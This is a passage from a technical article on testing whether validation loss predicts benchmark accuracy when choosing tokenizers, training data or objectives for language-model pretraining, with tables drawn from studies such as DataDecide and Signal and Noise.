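| Subwords, 717 million parameters | 46.2% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 37.6% |
| Bytes, 180 million, same compute | 41.7% | 37.7% | 39.6% | 33.9% |
| Bytes, 717 million, same amount of text | 44.2% | 36.8% | 42.2% | 35.4% |

At this budget, subwords gave higher accuracy and lower loss than bytes for both objectives. At equal compute, switching to bytes lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for the next-token model and 3.0 points for the diffusion model, although the increase in loss was far larger for diffusion. One reason may be that the diffusion models were already close to chance, which is about 31% without BoolQ, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

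Lee and colleagues also conclude that byte-level diffusion models do not improve with size, because their average accuracy fell from 37.7% to 36.8%. That drop comes entirely from BoolQ. Average accuracy on the other six benchmarks rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for the next-token models.

Even among diffusion models, the subword vocabulary with the lowest loss changed with model size and compute. At 180 million parameters, it was the 32,000-token vocabulary. At 717 million parameters and with more compute, vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens matched its loss and in some cases had a lower one. The researchers compared these vocabularies only by loss, so a team training a diffusion model still has no evidence on which of them gives the best accuracy.

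## How to test the correlation before choosing by loss

Most of the vocabulary studies chose a tokenizer by loss and measured accuracy on only a few models afterwards, if at all. Before relying on loss, a team can train small models that differ only in the setting it has to choose, measure loss and zero-shot accuracy on all of them, and check how often the two measures agree on which model is better.

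This test takes little compute. Training eight settings at two sizes (150 and 300 million parameters) with three random seeds each requires 48 runs. If every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, so all 48 runs together use about 6% as much compute as a single run with 7 billion parameters.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision and the target tasks | Synthesis |
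| 2. Measure every loss in one unit, on one text, with the same bytes of context | Published methods |
| 3. Drop tasks at chance, by a rule chosen beforehand | Dropping them is published practice; choosing the rule first is synthesis |
| 4. Vary only the setting in question | Published methods |
| 5. Repeat runs with different seeds | Published methods |
| 6. Correlate loss and accuracy within each size and family | Published methods |
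| 7. Repeat the test on a held-out family | Synthesis |
| 8. Check the result at a larger budget | Published methods |

Combining the steps in this order is also a synthesis, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

### Fixing the decision, the losses and the tasks

A team should state its decision specifically, such as which of eight tokenizers will give a 7-billion-parameter model the highest average zero-shot accuracy on ten named benchmarks, scored by answer text. It should also say how small a difference in accuracy it would ignore. If half a point does not matter, ranking by loss does no harm when it misorders only models whose accuracies are within half a point of each other.

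If the models use different tokenizers, the team should measure loss in bits per byte (BPB) and give each model the same number of bytes of context. For masked diffusion models, it should use exact likelihoods where it has enough compute to calculate them. It should also choose the validation text before seeing any benchmark scores, because a different text can change which training dataset gives the lower loss.

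The choice of validation text can change the predicted best learning rate even when the training data stays fixed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a mixture-of-experts model, describes how the developers predicted the best learning rate from the losses of smaller models. The prediction was 0.00051 with held-out training text and 0.00082 ± 0.00021 with revised validation sets. The developers used 0.00082 for the main run.

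Tasks at chance add noise and no information, so the team should drop them. A simple rule is to keep a task only if the test models' average score is more than two standard errors above chance. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 four-option questions, that means an average above about 27.5%. On BoolQ, the baseline should be 62%, the score a model gets by always answering "yes", rather than 50%. Gadre and colleagues used a stricter rule of 10 points above chance.

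The rule for choosing benchmarks should not depend on whether they agree with loss. In their study of ways to vary repeated text, Chen and colleagues kept five benchmarks partly because these showed "a plausible ordering relative to validation loss", so the later agreement between loss and accuracy is partly circular. Even if loss had nothing to do with accuracy, accuracy would rise as loss fell on about half of the benchmarks by chance, and a team that kept only those would find a correlation. The diffusion comparison that dropped BoolQ because accuracy fell as compute rose has a milder form of this risk.

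### Varying one setting and repeating the runs

If the candidates also differ in size or training data, the test cannot separate the effect of the setting from the effects of those differences. But keeping everything else identical can also be unfair. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the DCLM web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version. The original dataset gave a lower validation loss and a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the stricter version was better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

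Loss and accuracy agreed at each learning rate, so the team could have found a high correlation between them without noticing that its choice depended on the rate. The safest remedy is to tune the learning rate separately for each candidate.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that takes less compute, training the small models at a far lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between small models' losses and those of tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. However, they compared only datasets, not training objectives, and predicted loss, not accuracy. Models trained at such a low learning rate would probably score near chance on benchmarks, so a team could not use the same runs to test whether loss predicts accuracy.

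Repeated runs show how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 datasets. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points on most tasks. With that much noise, the difference between two settings with three runs each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 2-point gap on one task is weak evidence that one setting is better.

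Scores also fluctuate within a run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They tested checkpoints on nine task types with four worked examples in the prompt. Scores kept rising and falling on every type except machine translation, and answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong until late in training. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

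Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points for the overall average but 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions. Some of that variation may be real improvement. If it were all independent noise, the difference between two such models' final multiple-choice scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

Nishida and colleagues reduced the fluctuations by averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints, which also raised the mean score in most categories. A team that does this should average every candidate's checkpoints in the same way, because averaging changes the model as well as the measurement.

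Finding noisy benchmarks by comparing checkpoints from a single run takes little compute, but it does not replace repeated runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial parameters and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 when the runs differed in initial parameters and 0.86 when they differed in data order. But averaging the checkpoints of a single run cannot remove whatever made that run unusually good or bad.

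### How much noise lowers a correlation

Noise puts a ceiling on the correlation that even a perfect proxy could show. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of a score across settings, divided by its standard deviation between repeated runs of one setting. If the noise is independent of the true differences, the two variances add up, so noise accounts for $1/k^2$ of the observed variance. The remaining share, $1 - 1/k^2$, is the score's reliability. A proxy that tracked the true differences perfectly would then have this correlation with the observed scores:

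$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

Schaeffer and Koyejo estimated $k$ for the 85 tokenizers from configurations that Meister had trained twice, using 17 for BLiMP and 15 for the other benchmarks. Their ratios compare standard deviations, not variances, so the formula applies directly. The column for four runs uses the same formula with a quarter of the noise variance, because it averages four runs.

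| Benchmark | $k$ | Ceiling, one run | Ceiling, average of four runs | Correlation with BPB on benchmark text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 2.4 | 0.91 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| HumanEval | 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.93 | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.89 | −0.30 |
| MBPP | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.22 |

Noise in BPB lowers the one-run ceilings slightly further, to between 0.51 and 0.90. All four observed correlations are less than half their ceilings, so noise alone does not explain why they are weak.

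BPB on held-out training text had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, close in magnitude to the ceiling of 0.70, so it may rank these tokenizers on GSM8K about as well as any proxy could. The comparison is rough because the ceilings apply to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

The ceilings are uncertain. With only 15 repeated configurations, an estimated $k$ of 1.2 could easily have a true value of 1.0 or 1.4, which would change the ceiling from 0.55 to zero or 0.70. A weak correlation on a benchmark with such an uncertain ceiling is poor evidence that loss has failed as a proxy. Meister similarly advises readers to treat non-significant correlations for tokenizer features as undetected rather than absent.

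### Correlating within each size and family

Loss can correlate with accuracy across models of several sizes even if it fails to predict accuracy among models of the same size. The following invented example has three settings at each of three sizes.

| Model size | Bits per byte | Accuracy | Correlation within the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.10, 1.11, 1.12 | 40%, 41%, 42% | +1 |
| Medium | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 50%, 51%, 52% | +1 |
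| Large | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 60%, 61%, 62% | +1 |

Over all nine models, the correlation between BPB and accuracy is −0.98, but it is this strong only because larger models have both lower loss and higher accuracy, which a team choosing between settings would already know. At every size, the setting with the highest loss has the highest accuracy, and a team that chose by loss would pick the worst setting.

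To avoid this error, the team can subtract each size's average loss and average accuracy before combining the sizes. In the example, the correlation then becomes +1. When Schaeffer and Koyejo used this method on the published vocabulary data, the correlation between two kinds of loss fell from 0.989 to 0.057. The same adjustment works for models with different architectures or training data.

Correlations within a group will usually be weaker than pooled ones, even when loss predicts accuracy well, because settings within a group differ less in accuracy, so noise makes up more of the variance. The team should therefore estimate $k$ within each group and compare that group's correlation with its ceiling.

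### Counting correct decisions

A correlation does not directly give the chance of choosing correctly. Pairwise decision accuracy does. It is the share of pairs of settings that the proxy puts in the same order as the target benchmark:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing gives 50% on this measure. Without ties, the measure equals $(1 + \tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation, so 80% corresponds to $\tau = 0.6$.

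Pooling distorts this measure too. The nine models in the example form 36 pairs. Loss correctly orders the 27 pairs of models that differ in size and misorders the 9 pairs of equal size. Decision accuracy is therefore 75%, even though loss is wrong about every pair the team has to choose between.

Testing more settings makes a useless proxy less likely to do well by chance. It would get at least 80% of the pairs right about 12% of the time with five settings, but less than 1% of the time with ten. Noise limits decision accuracy, just as it limits correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, a perfect proxy would appear to get about 69% of pairs right when $k$ is 1.2 and 86% when it is 2.4.

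DataDecide is the largest public test of using small models to choose between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 next-token models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. All models used about 100 tokens per parameter, but the smaller models' second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the largest models' compute budget. The goal was to predict how the datasets would rank at 1 billion parameters by accuracy averaged over the three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks scored by answer text.

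Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of the pairs right. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. Among the benchmarks, ARC-Easy was predictable from very small runs, HellaSwag needed much more compute, and BoolQ was barely predictable before the target runs.

Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which benchmarks support good decisions. They defined signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores and noise as the standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave 2.6 points higher decision accuracy than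 the full benchmark.

The ratio is useful for screening benchmarks, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee correct rankings. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, had one of the highest ratios among the knowledge benchmarks, yet ranking by the scores of 150-million-parameter models put only 60% of the pairs in the right order. The ratio also depends on the candidates. The 25 datasets in DataDecide differ enough to spread scores widely, but eight similar tokenizers may not, so a team should recompute the ratio for its own settings.

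### Testing a held-out family and a larger budget

If a team uses one set of models to choose the validation text, the unit of loss and the benchmarks, the correlation on those models will overstate how well loss predicts benchmark accuracy. The team should keep these choices fixed and repeat the test on a second set of models, such as one with a different architecture or different training data. If the team is comparing tokenizers, the second set should cover the same range of tokenizers as the first.

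*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested whether tokenizer statistics such as compression predict benchmark scores. The results differed between languages, tasks and collections of models, and no pair of statistics explained more than 9% of the variance. Loss is a different kind of predictor, but a correlation between loss and accuracy found in one collection of models could also fail in another.

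A larger budget can also change the order of the settings. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of different datasets often cross as models grow, although they could not always separate real crossings from noise. A ranking at a single small size cannot predict these crossings. Among tokenizers, the full Llama 3 vocabulary had a clear advantage in loss at small budgets, but that advantage disappeared at the largest budget.

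*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a direct check. The developers had used loss to predict the best batch size and learning rate. They reasoned that if the prediction was right, halving the batch size and recalculating the learning rate should not improve benchmark scores. They trained both versions on 2 trillion tokens and compared the scores.

With only two settings, even if loss and accuracy were unrelated, they would rank the settings in the same order half the time. Training four settings with well-separated losses reduces the chance of a perfect match by luck to 1 in 24.

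### Substitutes for loss on general text

When loss on general text fails the test, a more specific measure may pass. The simplest is loss on the correct answer, which is much less noisy than accuracy for small models. In DataDecide, the probability of the correct answer was at least as good a proxy as any other at most small scales. Using this probability made MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. On the programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was close to useless as a proxy.

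Heineman and colleagues compared benchmark scores with correct-answer BPB for decisions from 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, benchmark score | Decision accuracy, correct-answer BPB |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
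| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These figures probably overstate how well BPB predicts accuracy. The paper defines decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so the last column seems to show how well small models' BPB predicts large models' BPB. DataDecide suggests that this difference matters, because on two mathematics benchmarks the probability of the correct answer remained a poor predictor of large models' accuracy. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% there only when the target was the large models' probability of the correct answer instead of their accuracy.

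Another weakness of correct-answer loss is its format term, the part that depends on how likely the model is to give any of the options. In DataDecide, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, was about as good a proxy as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much a model has learned about the subject. The format term can therefore be informative when choosing data, but it is mostly a nuisance when choosing tokenizers because it differs between them for reasons that do not affect accuracy.

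The decision term removes that nuisance. Across 24 tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for correct-answer BPB, though the two did about equally well on MMLU. But the decision term works only for models that can already tell the options apart. DataDecide tested the right option's share of the probability, which carries the same information as the decision term for each question. At small scales, this share was never a clearly better guide than the right option's raw probability, and it was worse on five of the ten tasks. It matched the raw probability only near the target model's compute, where accuracy was also a good guide. A team also can't compute the decision term for answers that the model writes itself.

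Other substitutes measure how well a model predicts worked solutions. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) introduced rBridge in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. It scores a small model by how well it predicts a stronger model's reasoning, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the task. They report that it ranks datasets with less than a hundredth of the compute needed by the best alternative, using models of at most 1 billion parameters to predict reasoning performance in models of up to 32 billion.

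Patel, Reddy and colleagues extended this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). They ran each model once over worked solutions and recorded ten statistics at every token, such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable. They then averaged each statistic using eight different weightings, such as one that favours rare tokens, to get 80 proxies.

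The evaluation of the proxies used six hard benchmarks and 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters each. Each round used four benchmarks to choose or fit a proxy and the other two to test it.

| Proxy | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single token-level proxy | 0.54 |
| Combination of three | 0.78 |
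| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The weak result for rBridge shows that a proxy that works for one decision may fail for another. Koh and colleagues designed rBridge to use small models to compare datasets, not to rank finished models from different developers.

The comparison with loss is not entirely fair. All 18 models had further training after pretraining, which can raise loss on web text without reducing reasoning ability. The paper describes the baseline as cross-entropy on 10 million tokens and mentions no conversion to bytes, although the model families use different tokenizers. The 0.81 correlation pools models that differ more than a hundredfold in size, so it does not show that the method can separate similar models. Each round chose its proxy using 60% of the models and tested it on all 18, so most of the test models had already been used to choose it.

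In DataDecide, one token-level proxy ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. The proxy was the share of tokens in the worked solutions that were among the model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens. Ranking by accuracy took over a tenth of the target's compute to do as well. But Patel and colleagues selected the best of the 80 proxies after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the best proxy varies by use. A team should choose the proxy on one set of candidates and test it on another.

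Token-level proxies are also a doubtful way to choose a tokenizer, because they measure how well a model predicts each token. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces them could score worse even if the model predicts the text equally well.

### When loss may decide

The rule below is a synthesis, and its thresholds are judgement calls. They matter less than choosing them before the test.

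A team can use loss to choose between two settings if the correlation passed the test for that kind of setting, on a held-out family and at a larger budget. A reasonable standard is that the lower-loss setting had the higher accuracy in at least 90% of held-out pairs whose losses differed by at least as much as the two candidates' losses do. The gap between the candidates' losses should also be several times the variation in loss between seeds. If noise makes 90% impossible, the team needs more runs or more benchmark questions before it can choose by loss.

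If loss orders distant pairs of candidates well but close pairs badly, the team can use it only to make a shortlist. Suppose that, in the test, loss correctly ordered 95% of pairs that differed by at least 0.01 BPB but only 60% of closer pairs. The team can then drop every candidate more than 0.01 BPB behind the leader and choose among the rest by accuracy, using several seeds for each. A substitute for loss that passed the same test can narrow the list further.

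The team needs to measure accuracy directly if loss did not track accuracy in the test, or if it has not run the test and the candidates differ in objective or tokenizer. It also needs to measure accuracy if it plans to fine-tune the model, since several studies found that fine-tuning reversed the models' order. If the small models score at chance, the team needs larger models to compare accuracy.

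Measuring accuracy directly is also necessary when the better setting costs more to train or run, because loss does not show how much accuracy improves. In tests for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a new attention mechanism lowered loss by only about 0.02 but raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 5 points. At the rate of 20 points per nat assumed earlier, the team would have expected a gain of 0.4 points and might have decided the change was not worth its cost.
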